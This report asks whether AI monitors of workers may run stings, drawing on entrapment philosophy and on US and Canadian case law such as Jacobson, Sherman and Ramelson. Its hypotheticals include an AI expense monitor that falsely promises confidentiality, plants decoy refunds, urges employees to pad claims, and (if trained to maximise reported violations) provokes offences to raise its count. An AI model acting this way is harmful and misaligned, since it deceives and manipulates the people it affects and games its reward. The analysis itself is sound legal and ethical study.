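# Should AI overseers be allowed to create conditions that invite human wrongdoing?

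## What an AI overseer is, and what counts as a sting

An AI overseer is an AI system that watches people for wrongdoing on someone's behalf and reports or acts on what it finds. Employers already use such systems. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in its workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Other products check expense claims for fraud.

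A sting covertly creates an opportunity for wrongdoing to see who takes it. Police officers, journalists and employers have all run stings. Entrapment is a kind of sting in which the person running it gets someone to commit a wrongful act in order to expose or punish them for it. An AI overseer that can hold a conversation or issue a payment could also run stings, so its operators have to decide whether to allow this.

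Suppose that a company gives an AI monitor the job of keeping expense claims honest. The monitor could go about it in four ways:

- It reads the claims that employees submit and flags those that do not match the receipts.
- It issues a duplicate refund for a hotel bill that the company has already repaid, leaves it unclaimed in the employee's account, and waits to see who takes it.
- It tells an employee "this chat is confidential", asks about padding claims, and passes the answers to the finance department.
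- It urges an employee to pad a claim, and reports the employee who does so.

### From watching to entrapping

Reading expense claims is passive monitoring, which records what people do without altering the choices they face. Ramp, a company that sells expense software, says its AI checker has caught personal Amazon purchases inside a business order, memos that contradict the receipt, and subscriptions to the dating app Hinge on a company card. Business Travel News' *AI Auditing Fraud Detection Tops Satisfaction Levels* reports that fewer than 30 percent of surveyed buyers said they used AI for expense auditing and fraud detection.

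Monitoring can be secret and still be passive. *The Concept of Entrapment* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2017) gives the example of police officers who hide behind trees with speed guns. The drivers still choose their own speed. Some software does intervene in people's choices. Ramp's agent, for example, declines purchases at the moment of sale if they break company policy, according to PYMNTS's *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time*. This removes an opportunity for wrongdoing, whereas a sting adds one.

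*Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2022) sorts operations that add an opportunity into three types. One type is the virtue test, which gives someone the chance to do wrong in order to learn what they will do. In the paper's example, two people disagree about whether a colleague named Kim is a thief. One of them, sure that Kim is honest, proposes leaving some money out to prove it. This tester wants Kim to ignore the money. The duplicate refund is also a virtue test if the company only wants to find out who will take it. The refund is a decoy, a planted object whose use the company records as evidence. The paper also allows for virtue tests in which the tester hopes that the target (the person under test) will fail, but in the plain case nobody is aiming at the wrongful act.

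Temptation involves a further aim. On Hill and colleagues' account, a tempted person feels an urge to do something and is somewhat conflicted about it, and an intentional tempter sets out to produce that urge. In their example, someone posing as a pensioner to lure out a mugger adopts a doddery walk and "accidentally" drops some cash, without ever mentioning a mugging. The expense monitor could also tempt without words, by making the duplicate refund unusually large and issuing it just before payday to an employee whose recent claims suggest money trouble. The refund would look ordinary to an outsider, but it would be a temptation if the monitor chose that sum and that day to make the employee want to keep the money.

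Entrapment requires communication. The monitor that urges an employee to pad a claim might write, "Everyone rounds up the mileage. Put down sixty kilometres and I'll approve it." Hill and colleagues think entrapment is harder to justify than temptation or virtue testing, mainly because the monitor asks for the act it intends to report.

If the employee refuses and the monitor tries again, or offers a bonus, it is also using inducement, which means pressure, persuasion, repeated offers or unusual rewards that go beyond providing an opportunity. Haeg gives a typical case in *Entrapment and Manipulation*. An undercover officer at a university party asks a guest to deliver some drugs down the street. The guest declines, the officer insists that he needs the sale and is too busy to go himself, and the guest gives in.

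### Hill, McLeod and Tanyi's definition of entrapment

Hill and colleagues define entrapment by five conditions. They call the entrapping party the "agent", but this report uses "entrapper" because "agent" has another meaning in AI.

1. The entrapper plans that the target commit an act.
2. The act is of a type that is criminal, immoral, embarrassing or socially frowned upon. One measure is how much the target would mind if an employer, friends, family or the public found out.
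3. The entrapper procures the act by solicitation, persuasion or incitement.
4. The entrapper intends that evidence should link the act to the target. Someone else might detect the act, or the target might confess.
5. In procuring the act, the entrapper intends to gain the power to prosecute or expose the target, or to give that power to a third party.

The procurement condition separates entrapment from a decoy. To procure an act here means to influence the target's will through what one communicates. Leaving a wallet on the pavement does not procure a theft, but adding "You could steal that!" as encouragement does, if the remark has its effect. In their 2022 paper, Hill and colleagues add that a bare request or recommendation can be enough, as can a heavy hint, a threat or a bribe. Drugging someone into the act does not count, because it bypasses the will. Procurement is therefore wider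 than inducement, and a monitor that politely suggests padding just once meets the condition if the employee acts on the suggestion.

The two conditions about evidence and exposure replace stricter ones from earlier writers. Stitt and James required that the entrapper actually arrest the target, and Dworkin that the entrapper be in a position to observe the crime. Hill and colleagues reply with two counterexamples that look like entrapment. In the first, the target dies while committing the crime, before anyone can make an arrest. In the second, an officer on the way to watch the crime has a car accident and arrives an hour late, but still finds the target's clothing fibres on a screw in the doorway.

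They explain why entrapment requires an intention to expose with the example of a corrupt policeman who talks a colleague into joining a protection racket and has no wish to see him caught. He has drawn his colleague into a crime, but this is collusion, not entrapment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could convince people to commit crimes that they otherwise would not, and could pay them if it had access to a credit card and a labour-hire platform. Such a system would be procuring crimes, but it would not be entrapping anyone unless it, or whoever ran it, also meant to catch them.

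Hill and colleagues leave out a condition that many definitions, including Haeg's, contain, that the target would not otherwise have committed the crime. Suppose that a seasoned criminal was waiting to recruit the target for the same job but fled when the undercover officer approached. The target would have committed the crime anyway, but Hill and colleagues still count this as entrapment because the officer's words moved him to do it. An employee who was likely to pad the claim anyway can therefore still be entrapped. Some courts give great weight to predisposition, a readiness to commit the offence before the authorities made contact, but they use it to decide whether to hold the target responsible.

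The definition also applies beyond the police. Hill and colleagues first state it for law-enforcement officers and their deputies, then drop that restriction and include acts that are not crimes. *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2024) calls the resulting types "state" and "private" entrapment, each either "criminal" or "moral". The examples below come from the 2022 paper.

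| | The act is a crime | The act is compromising but not a crime |
|---|---|---|
| State entrapment | An undercover officer asks a suspected dealer to sell drugs | A security service leads an enemy spy into a boast that will get him recalled |
| Private entrapment | A vigilante poses as a child and invites a suspected molester to abuse her | A journalist gets a politician to do something shameful in order to publish it |

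The company's monitor falls in the lower row. An employee it talks into making a false mileage claim probably commits fraud, while one it talks into booking a business-class seat against company policy only breaks the rules. If the police ask the company to run the operation for them, the monitor's operator becomes their deputy and the case moves to the upper row.

The entrapper also does not need to have a particular person in mind. Hill and colleagues imagine a billboard that encourages whoever walks past to do something wrong. Integrity tests, in which an organisation stages a situation that lets an official or employee misbehave, can likewise be given to anyone at random or targeted at a person already under suspicion.

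Applying the five conditions to software takes some interpretation, because three of them concern what the entrapper plans or intends. The conditions are easy to apply if a manager instructs the monitor to talk people into padding and then report them, since the manager has the plan and the monitor carries it out. The case is harder if developers trained the monitor to maximise the number of violations it reports, and it starts urging employees to pad because that raises the count. No human planned the padding, but the employee's position is the same, and it seems more sensible to look at what the system steers towards than to conclude that nobody entrapped anyone.

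Hill and colleagues want a definition of entrapment that leaves open whether it is wrong, just as "killing", unlike "murder", leaves open whether the act was lawful. They treat three questions as separate: whether entrapment took place, whether the entrapper acted wrongly, and whether the target is to blame.

### The confidential chat

The monitor that promises confidentiality is harder to classify. If it asks "Have you ever padded a claim?" and the employee says yes, the monitor has procured the admission but not the padding, which had already happened. An admission to one's employer can be embarrassing, and the spy's boast in the table shows that Hill and colleagues are willing to treat getting someone to say something as entrapment. Read literally, their conditions could make the chat entrapment into a confession, though most people would probably call it a trick to obtain evidence.

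Small changes of wording matter when a question is about the future. In 2017 Hill and colleagues wrote that asking suspected dealers whether they have any drugs is not entrapment on Stitt and James's definition, because the officer has not asked them to sell. In 2022 they listed "Do you have any drugs for sale?" among the ways of procuring a sale. The two passages are compatible if the first question is only a request for information and the second is an implied request to buy. Similarly, "Do people here pad their claims?" is a request for information, while "Would you like me to put that taxi through twice?" is an offer.

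None of the five conditions includes the false promise. Hill and colleagues deliberately left deception out of their definition because a plain-clothes detective can ask to buy drugs while merely withholding that they are a detective. The definition therefore largely leaves out the feature of the chat that an employee would be most likely to resent.

### Changing the gain and changing the belief about being watched

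A sting can change what the target stands to gain, what the target believes about being watched, or both. The duplicate refund puts new money within reach, while the company says nothing new about who checks the accounts. The confidential chat doesn't change what an employee can gain by padding a claim, but it makes the employee think it is safe to talk about doing so. This is a false assurance of privacy, which means recording people while telling them, or deliberately leading them to believe, that they are unobserved. It goes further than hiding a camera, just as denying that there is a camera goes further than not mentioning one. The urging monitor tends to change both the gain and the belief, since it offers money and the offer comes from the system that approves claims.

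Research on lying suggests that how honest people are depends a good deal on whether they think they are being watched. In *Preferences for truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled experiments in which people privately observe a random result, such as the roll of a die, and earn more by reporting a better one. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the experimenters raised the payoff 500-fold. They conclude that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want others to see them as honest.

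*Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compares two games. In one, the random draw appears on the participant's screen. In the other, participants first choose a colour in their heads, so nobody can identify an individual lie. Whether lies could be observed had such a strong effect that differences between treatments were more likely to disappear in the on-screen game.

Both studies used games, and neither tested a false promise of privacy at work. They still give some reason to expect that an employee who would leave a generous refund alone might behave differently after being told that nobody is watching. A false assurance of privacy may come closer to showing what people do in private, which is what an employer wants to know. But it also gives employees a reason to doubt the company's later promises of confidentiality, including those about a whistleblowing line.

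### What software changes

People have run all of these operations without AI, but they were labour-intensive because somebody had to play the part. The Dutch child-protection organisation Terre des Hommes created Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old girl, to find people who pay children for sexual acts on webcam. Four researchers controlled her. In ten weeks she conversed with about 20,000 people, of whom the organisation identified 1,000, according to The Week's *Meet Sweetie*. The Asser Institute's *Sweetie 2.0* explains that the first version could deal with only a limited number of offenders because officers had to take part in the chats, and that its successor automated the conversation.

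Current systems can reach far more people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries in one week, roughly forty times Sweetie's weekly rate. Those people had accepted an open invitation to talk about AI, so this was not a sting. But a company that can interview that many people can also test that many, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of tests. Ramp's agent screens every transaction with 99% accuracy, according to PYMNTS. If the remaining 1% are misjudgements, a firm with 100,000 transactions a year would have 1,000 of them.

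Software can also fit each test to its target. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics* describes agents that look for spending trends that might signal fraud, learn from how staff use the system, and answer employees' questions over Slack, email or text. The article doesn't describe a sting, but a monitor with the same access would have data on what a particular employee tends to overspend on, and the employee would already be used to getting messages from it.

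In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) expects that AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Kolt also warns of "perfect enforcement", in which even the most minor infractions are detected and penalised because human attention no longer limits enforcement. That warning concerns offences that people commit unprompted, but an overseer that runs stings could also prompt additional ones.

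Finally, software can keep a complete record. PYMNTS notes that each decision by Ramp's agent leaves an audit trail, and a monitor that talks to employees could store every word of every conversation. An employee's careless answer would stay on file, along with the monitor's own messages. A court or a lawyer could then check who first brought up padding the claim, as long as the company preserves the log and hands it over.

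## Jacobson v. United States: a conviction overturned after two years of government letters

American courts often have to decide from letters, recordings and chat logs whether the authorities caught someone committing a crime or talked them into it. In a leading case, *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn the conviction of Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who had ordered child pornography from postal inspectors posing as a mail-order company.

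### The letters

In February 1984 Jacobson, then 56, ordered two magazines from a California adult bookstore. The magazines showed nude boys but no sexual activity, and receiving them was legal. He testified that he had expected pictures of men 18 or older. Within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children through the mail. In the month the law took effect, postal inspectors found his name on the bookstore's mailing list.

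Over the next two and a half years, two government agencies wrote to him through five invented organisations and a false pen pal:

- In January 1985 an inspector wrote as the "American Hedonist Society", which professed a right to read whatever one likes. Jacobson joined and filled in a questionnaire. He marked "pre-teen sex" as something he enjoyed, but added that he opposed paedophilia.
- In May 1986 a false research company asked about his interest in "youthful" people, without making clear whether it meant minors. Jacobson replied that he was interested in "teenage sexuality" and asked it to keep his name confidential.
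- The "Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow" posed as a lobbying group that wanted to repeal most laws on sexual activity and would pay for its work with catalogue sales. Jacobson answered its survey and wrote that freedom of the press was under attack.
- An inspector wrote as "Carl Long", using a technique called mirroring, which means echoing whatever interests the target expresses. Jacobson told him that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties, and stopped writing after two letters.

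After 26 months of this, the government had no evidence that Jacobson had ever intentionally possessed child pornography. Both agencies then offered to sell him some. The Customs Service sent a brochure from a fictitious Canadian company, and Jacobson placed an order, which the agency never filled. The Postal Service wrote as the "Far Eastern Trading Company", dismissed concern about pornography as "hysterical nonsense", and offered a way past the "prying eyes" of customs. It told Jacobson that American lawyers had advised that nobody could open its packages without a judge's authorisation. It also asked him to sign a statement that he was not an undercover officer trying to entrap the company.

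Jacobson ordered a magazine from the catalogue. Inspectors delivered a photocopy, arrested him and searched his house. They found the two 1984 magazines and the government's mailings, but nothing else to suggest an interest in child pornography. He testified that the letters had made him curious about the "hysteria".

### The subjective test

Federal courts use what lawyers call the subjective test for entrapment, because it depends on the defendant's state of mind. Courts consider whether the government induced the crime or merely offered an opportunity, and whether the defendant was predisposed to commit it before the government made contact. A defendant needs some evidence on both points before a judge will put entrapment to the jury. The prosecution must then prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt. Defendants can raise entrapment even while denying the crime, according to the U.S.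 Department of Justice's *646. Recent Entrapment Cases*.

The test goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), decided when selling alcohol was illegal. An agent posing as a tourist got talking to Sorrells, a fellow veteran of his wartime army division, and asked him for liquor three times before Sorrells fetched some. The Court reasoned that Congress could not have meant the Prohibition Act to cover a sale that an agent had instigated and lured someone into making.

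The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherman v. United States* (1958) limited how the prosecution may prove predisposition. An informer named Kalchinian met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently being treated for drug addiction. Kalchinian said his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman to find him narcotics. Sherman refused, then dodged the question, and gave in after several more requests. The prosecution pointed to his two earlier drug convictions, but the Court said that a nine-year-old conviction for selling and a five-year-old one for possession could not prove he was ready to sell, particularly since he was trying to give up drugs.

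The government could not deny responsibility for Kalchinian's actions either, although the agent in charge had never asked him how he approached Sherman. A police force that collected reports of violations from an AI monitor without asking how the monitor obtained them would be in much the same position.

### What the majority decided

In Jacobson's case the government did not dispute that it had induced the crime, so only predisposition was at issue. Justice White, writing for the majority, divided the evidence by date. The only evidence from before the first letter was the 1984 order, which was legal and which White thought showed at most a general sexual interest. He added that most people obey the law even when they disapprove of it, so having done something while it was lawful is weak evidence that someone would do it once it was illegal. Jacobson's answers to the surveys showed his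 inclinations but not a readiness to commit this crime.

White accepted that Jacobson had become predisposed by the time he ordered in 1987. But by then the government had spent two and a half years persuading him that he had, or ought to have, a right to this material. It could not prove that his predisposition was independent of that effort.

The ruling was narrow. Police may still offer to buy or sell drugs and arrest whoever accepts. White thought Jacobson would have been unlikely to get even a jury instruction on entrapment if the agents had simply offered him the material and he had promptly ordered it. The Court set no maximum number of letters and did not require agents to have reasonable suspicion before they first write to someone.

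White gave little separate attention to the promise about unopened mail. He listed it alongside the complaints about censorship and the statement Jacobson had to sign, and concluded that together they suggested Jacobson "ought to be allowed" to receive the material. He treated the promise as part of an argument for breaking the law, and did not discuss whether it made Jacobson less afraid of being caught. The promise was still a false assurance of privacy, because the people who made it were watching him and had packed the package themselves. Jacobson wrote with his order that he wanted "to be discreet in order to protect you and me", so he was evidently thinking about detection. The Court did not decide whether such a promise would amount to inducement on its own.

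### The dissent

Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Court should assess predisposition when agents first suggest a crime, not when they first make contact. On that view, the questionnaires and the pen pal were only preliminaries. Jacobson received two offers of illegal material, ordered both times, and said he would order more. He could have thrown the letters away, and nobody begged him as Kalchinian had begged Sherman.

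O'Connor also worried that in later cases a bribe-taker could claim that hearing how much money was available had created the wish to take it, and that lower courts might read the decision as requiring reasonable suspicion before the government contacted anyone. White answered that courts had examined the government's earlier conduct ever since Sorrells. He also pointed to the government's 1980 guidelines, which allowed inducements only when the target was reasonably thought to be involved in similar crimes or when the opportunity was designed to attract people who were already predisposed.

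The dispute over the starting date matters for an AI overseer because it might exchange hundreds of ordinary messages with an employee before suggesting anything improper. O'Connor's approach would give those messages little weight, while the majority's would let a jury consider whether they had helped make the employee willing to accept the final offer.

### The objective test

Four U.S. Supreme Court justices reached the same result in Sherman's case for a different reason. Justice Frankfurter called the appeal to what Congress intended "sheer fiction", since Sherman had done exactly what the statute prohibited. He thought courts should instead look at the methods the police used, and refuse to convict if those methods were likely to tempt people who would normally resist, not only those ready to commit the crime. He argued that if the police solicit two suspects in the same way, one should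 not go to jail merely because he has a criminal record.

Under this approach, called the objective test, courts disregard predisposition and decide whether the government's persuasion created a substantial risk that the person tempted would offend. *Entrapment* traces the test through several later dissents and the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The main objection to the test is that it could let habitual criminals go free. The Sherman majority quoted Judge Learned Hand, who feared that convictions for secret offences might become impossible if prosecutors could not answer a claim of inducement with evidence that the defendant was ready to offend.

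Several states, including Alaska, California and Michigan, use an objective test. Canadian and British courts also look mainly at what the police did, and the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the police stayed essentially passive. In *People of the State of Michigan v Jayneel Ravindra Jade*, Hood (2026) restated Michigan's test for the majority of the state's Supreme Court. A defendant succeeds if the police used tactics that could have induced a hypothetical law-abiding person in similar circumstances to commit the offence, or if police conduct was too reprehensible to tolerate, whether or not it caused the crime.

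A judge decides whether there was entrapment, and the defendant has to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The twelve factors for judging inducement include appeals to friendship, excessive payment, government pressure, and a guarantee that the act is legal. Another is whether the defendant was known to commit the crime in question, so even this objective test depends partly on the defendant's past.

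### Recent rulings on online stings

Jayneel Jade answered an escort advertisement for a woman listed as 20. The officer behind it then claimed to be 15. Jade wrote "Got to be 16", the officer repeated that she was 15, and police arrested him when he came to the hotel. In July 2026, Hood sent the case back without deciding whether this was entrapment, because the trial judge had not properly considered whether the police had escalated Jade's conduct from a lesser offence, which Jade seemed willing to commit, to a more serious one. Justice Zahra, dissenting in part, replied that revealing the age could not have induced Jade because it had made the offer less attractive to him.

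The Michigan Court of Appeals decided *People of the State of Michigan v Aaron James Nowicki* (2026) two weeks later. An officer had set up a profile on Grindr, a dating app for adults, that gave his age as 18 and showed a 20-year-old colleague with his face obscured. Nowicki wrote to him, and mid-conversation the officer sent a message that read only "15". The judges called the sting a "fishing operation" because the police had no particular target and no reason to think that Grindr users were likely to solicit minors. The judges also thought that an ambiguous message could lead a law-abiding person from a legal act into an illegal one without noticing. They ordered a new trial because Nowicki's lawyer had never raised entrapment, and left the trial judge to decide whether it had occurred.

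Federal judges have also looked closely at how decoys talk to people. In *United States v. Spradley* (Bacharach, 2025), the majority vacated the conviction of a 56-year-old man who had offered $500 for a weekend of sex in reply to an advertisement. A deputy sheriff posing as the advertiser said she was 17, and Spradley later drove across a state line to meet her. The majority held that the jury should have heard about entrapment. The deputy had discussed food, films and Spradley's pet bird with him, and a jury could have found that this exploited his loneliness. Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the deputy had given Spradley a chance to back out by asking whether her age was a problem. Spradley can be retried.

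These rulings have not made the defence easy to win. In *United States v. Wakker*, a federal appeals court rejected it where an agent had answered the defendant's own advertisement. An Oregon court likewise upheld a conviction from an online sting in *State v. Kapsalis*.

### Applying both tests to the expense monitor

Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge, so neither test applies to an employer that only dismisses people. But suppose the police have asked the company to run its monitor and intend to prosecute.

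The duplicate refund is the easiest case because both tests treat it as a mere opportunity if the sum is ordinary and nobody encourages the employee to keep it. The tests could give different results if the monitor makes the refund very large. A judge using the objective test might decide that the sum would tempt people who normally resist. Under the subjective test, the prosecution could still win by proving that this employee had kept such refunds before.

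The confidential chat falls largely outside both tests. If the employee admits to padding a claim last year, the monitor did not induce it, so any objection to the false promise has to rest on rules about evidence or privacy. The promise matters under the tests if the employee then pads a new claim because they believe nobody is checking. In the Jade case, Zahra accepted that police might induce a crime by giving someone "false comfort" about escaping liability. On that reasoning, telling the employee that "finance never sees this chat" could count as inducement under either test.

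The tests differ most in how they apply to the monitor that urges padding. Suppose it suggests to two employees that they round up their mileage, and both do so. One has invented trips before, and the other has a clean record. A jury applying the subjective test could convict the first and acquit the second, even if it found that the monitor had induced both. Under Frankfurter's test, the outcome would normally be the same for both, and both would have a good argument for entrapment because the suggestion came from the system that approves their claims.

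### Using past data to prove readiness

Prosecutors could point to only two old convictions in Sherman's case and one lawful purchase in Jacobson's. A company with an AI monitor might have years of claims, messages and travel records. If 100 employees accepted the monitor's suggestion, the company could search each person's history for signs that they had been ready all along, and most histories would probably contain something, such as a rounded mileage figure or a personal purchase on the company card. Under the two decisions, the defence could answer that old misconduct may prove little about readiness now, and that a general tendency is not readiness to commit a particular crime. For example, rounding 58 kilometres up to 60 does not show that an employee was willing to invent a trip.

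A risk score could make such weak evidence look stronger. If a model correctly predicts that 70 percent of employees with a certain spending pattern would pad a claim if asked, the other 30 percent still have the same score, so the score alone could not prove any one person's readiness beyond reasonable doubt. Frankfurter's older worry also applies. A defendant who claims entrapment invites evidence about their past, and jurors may hold that past against them when deciding guilt.

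Software may also choose the target. In *United States v. Fulsom*, a case before the US Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals, a dating app's algorithm matched a man with an undercover agent's profile. Such a match reflects how the software pairs profiles and is poor evidence that the man was looking to commit a crime.

It would be harder to tell which evidence predates the first contact than it was in Jacobson's case, where the first government letter had a date. An assistant that employees consult every day has no obvious moment of first contact. It may also mirror their attitudes, as "Carl Long" did, so a complaint about stingy travel rules could partly reflect what the assistant had been telling them. If an employee admits to past padding in the confidential chat and the monitor then urges more, the prosecution can cite the admission as proof that the employee was ready to do it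 before the monitor ever spoke to them.

The objective test avoids most of these problems because it judges the monitor's conduct. It still requires a judge to guess how a hypothetical person would respond, which is harder when the software writes a different message for each target. When everyone receives the same message, the company's results could help. If 40 out of 100 employees with clean records accepted the offer, the company could hardly argue that it tempted only people already prepared to cheat.

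## Project Raphael: when Canadian police may test people online without suspecting them individually

Unlike American federal agents, Canadian police need reasonable suspicion before they offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime. They can suspect a particular person, or suspect that a crime is going on in a particular place and then test anyone they find there. In *R. v. Ramelson* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada explained what counts as a place on a website. The case arose from Project Raphael, in which police in York Region, near Toronto, posed online as under-age sex workers.

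### The operation

York Regional Police began by looking for the children. For two weeks in December 2013 they investigated sellers on Backpage, a classified-advertising website with an escort section. They identified 31 sex workers who looked under 18, and nine of them were. But selling sex is not itself a crime in Canada, so the police depended on the sex workers' cooperation, and many were afraid of their pimps or did not see themselves as victims. Inspector Thai Truong therefore designed an operation aimed at buyers:

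1. Officers posted escort advertisements on Backpage. These gave the age as 18, the lowest the site allowed, and used words such as "young" and "new".
2. When someone replied, an officer imitated a teenager by text message and agreed to a transaction.
3. After the deal was made, the officer revealed that the sex worker was under age.
4. If the buyer carried on, the officer invited him to a hotel room, where police arrested him.

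The police lowered the age the officer claimed to be as the project went on. They made 32 arrests in 2014 and 2015, when the officer usually claimed to be 16. They made 53 in 2016, when the claimed age was 15, and 19 in 2017, when it was 14. In all, they made 104 arrests in 20 days online. Truong wanted to concentrate on the most serious offences, but the lower age also exposed the men to heavier charges.

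In March 2017, Corey Ramelson replied to an advertisement for "Michelle", 18, and a friend. Its photographs showed an officer in her thirties, with her face hidden, wearing a T-shirt from a local high school. After 27 minutes of messages, once they had agreed on a deal, the officer wrote that "Michelle" and her friend were under 18, and then that they were 14. Ramelson said the girls in the photographs looked older, but he went to the hotel. After he was convicted of three offences, he asked the court to halt the case, arguing that the police had entrapped him.

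Truong divided the people who answered the advertisements into three groups. Some wanted only adults, some were not looking for a minor but would accept one, and some were looking for a minor. The police were targeting the last two groups, but Truong said they could only tell who belonged to which group by talking to them.

Men who wanted only adults therefore gave the police their phone numbers and details of their sexual preferences, and then received an offer to commit a serious crime they had not been looking for. Most people who replied apparently broke off as soon as they heard the age, and the police did not arrest them. The police kept no count, so nobody knows how many people they tested for each arrest. Backpage would not have accepted an advertisement that gave an age under 18, but officers could have revealed the age in their first text message. That would have spared these men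 most of the conversation, and nobody would have learned the age only after committing himself to a deal, when it may be harder to back out.

### The rule in R. v. Mack

The Canadian rule comes from a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *R. v. Mack*. Police can commit entrapment in two ways:

- They give someone an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonable suspicion that the person is already engaged in criminal activity, and without conducting a "bona fide inquiry".
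- They have that suspicion, or are conducting such an inquiry, but go beyond offering an opportunity and induce the crime.

Police may test people they do not individually suspect only as part of a bona fide (good-faith) inquiry. They must reasonably suspect that crime is occurring in a precisely defined space, and they must genuinely be trying to investigate and suppress it. They may then test anyone associated with that space. In *R. v. Barnes* (1991), the Court allowed Vancouver police to approach anyone in a six-block area known for drug dealing and ask to buy drugs.

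Reasonable suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility of crime, not a probability, but the police have to show a judge the facts behind it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) rules out hunches and characteristics that many innocent people share. An AI overseer's risk score would probably fail this standard if the police could not explain what produced it.

Even when police suspect someone, they may not induce that person to commit a crime. According to the case summary *Regina v Mack*, judges decide whether police went beyond an offer by considering how an average person not predisposed to the crime would have responded. The defendant's own predisposition, which decided Jacobson's case, cannot justify an improper sting. The Supreme Court of Canada thought, as Justice Frankfurter did in Sherman's case, that considering predisposition would permit unequal treatment.

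If a defendant proves entrapment, the judge stays the proceedings, which ends the prosecution without acquitting the defendant. Judges do this because the state should not obtain a conviction by such means. They are supposed to order a stay only in the "clearest of cases".

The rule could change the result for the expense monitor's duplicate refund, the easiest case under the American tests. If the police had a company send such refunds to all its employees without already having grounds to suspect that kind of theft among them, a Canadian court could find entrapment, even if the sum was small and nobody encouraged the employees to keep it.

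### Two phone calls in R. v. Ahmad

In Ahmad, the Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule to two men whom police had phoned after tips that they sold drugs. The police did not know whether either tip was reliable, so they had no reasonable suspicion when they called.

A police officer called Javid Ahmad after hearing that someone called "Romeo" sold drugs from that number. They talked briefly before the officer asked for two grams of cocaine. All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that this was not entrapment. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2020), the majority reasoned that what Ahmad said had confirmed enough of the tip before the officer asked to buy.

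A police officer phoned Landon Williams, checked only that he was "Jay", and asked for $80 worth of crack cocaine. Williams sold it to him and sold him more eleven days later. Williams accepted that the evidence proved his guilt, but the Court stayed the case by five votes to four because the officer had asked for the drugs before he had reasonable suspicion.

Whether each man had a conviction therefore depended on the order of a few sentences. In the majority's view, police make an offer when they ask a question and the target can commit the crime simply by answering "yes". An AI overseer that chats with suspects would have to establish its grounds before asking such a question.

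The majority accepted that a phone number could count as a place, but warned that police can reach far more people through technology than on a street. It listed six factors to help judges decide whether police have defined a virtual space narrowly enough:

1. the seriousness of the crime;
2. the time of day, and the number of activities and people that the operation might affect;
3. whether racial profiling, stereotyping or reliance on vulnerabilities influenced the choice of place;
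4. how much privacy people expect there;
5. the importance of the space to freedom of expression;
6. whether less intrusive ways of investigating are available.

### Why online spaces need tighter limits

In Ramelson's case, the Court had to apply these factors to a website. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for all nine judges, thought that comparisons with streets and neighbourhoods could mislead. The officers in Vancouver had to approach people one at a time, whereas Project Raphael's first advertisements drew so many replies that the police stopped answering email. People also behave differently online, where they may be unusually frank or pretend to be someone else. Online conversations leave lasting records, so people who fear that the police are listening may censor themselves or stay away.

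Karakatsanis concluded that judges can tell little from a website's boundaries about how many people an operation will reach or how deeply it will intrude on them. Judges should also look at what people use the space for and how they interact there. Police may have to limit their offers to one part of a site, or to people who use it in a particular way. They must be especially precise in places that racial, religious or sexual minorities use.

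A site with many purposes will usually be too broad for police to test people there without suspecting them individually. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed an exception where crime is pervasive, and cited an earlier case about fentanyl trafficking on the dark web, a part of the internet reached through anonymising software. The Court also advised police to consider keeping data that would show the scope of an operation, while limiting the intrusion on privacy. The defendant has to prove entrapment, so missing data can make a trial unfair.

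### Why Ramelson lost

Justice de Sa first rejected Ramelson's claim, then accepted it after Ahmad. In the second ruling, he noted that most activity, even in Backpage's escort section, did not involve minors. The advertisement gave an age of 18 and the photographs showed an adult, so replying did not indicate that the caller wanted a child. The Ontario Court of Appeal overturned the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that de Sa had focused too much on the number of people affected.

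Karakatsanis found that Truong's testimony supported reasonable suspicion. Truong's force had identified 85 juvenile sex workers between 2011 and 2016, and he had interviewed hundreds of sex workers himself. She defined the space as advertisements in the York Region escort section that emphasised extreme youth. The advertisements the police wrote could not have been the source of their suspicion, but they copied a type that already appeared there every day. Users also had to open an advertisement and send a text message before they met an officer.

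She acknowledged that the operation had probably affected many people who would not have offended on their own. The Vancouver officers had been looking for people with drugs to sell, which few passers-by could supply. Project Raphael made its offer to people who had already decided to pay for sex, so they were more likely to accept. But a buyer commits the crime by agreeing to go ahead after learning that the person is underage, whatever he was originally looking for. In her view, Parliament had also meant to catch men who were merely indifferent to the person's age.

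The seriousness of the crime and the lack of alternatives counted heavily against Ramelson. The police had already tried approaching sellers, with limited success, and a child in this position is unlikely to report a buyer.

Ramelson also objected that the police had suspected offences involving people under 18 but had offered him one involving 14-year-olds. Karakatsanis replied that the offence police offer need only be rationally connected and proportionate to the one they suspect. The sex workers in the 2013 investigation had started at an average age of 14.8, and the mandatory minimum sentences for the two offences differed by only six months.

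### Objections to the ruling

Ramelson's lawyers argued that if requiring users to click and reply were enough to make an online space narrow, almost any website would count. Karakatsanis answered that the advertisements also hinted at youth. But the hints do not seem to have filtered people well, since most who replied left once they learned the age.

The evidence was also mainly about sellers. It showed that minors were working through Backpage, but the suspected crime depended on whether buyers were seeking someone under 18. The Court conceded that there was too little evidence of buyers specifically seeking children under 16. It had better grounds to suspect that some buyers wanted 16- or 17-year-olds, but it had to infer this from the constant stream of advertisements stressing youth.

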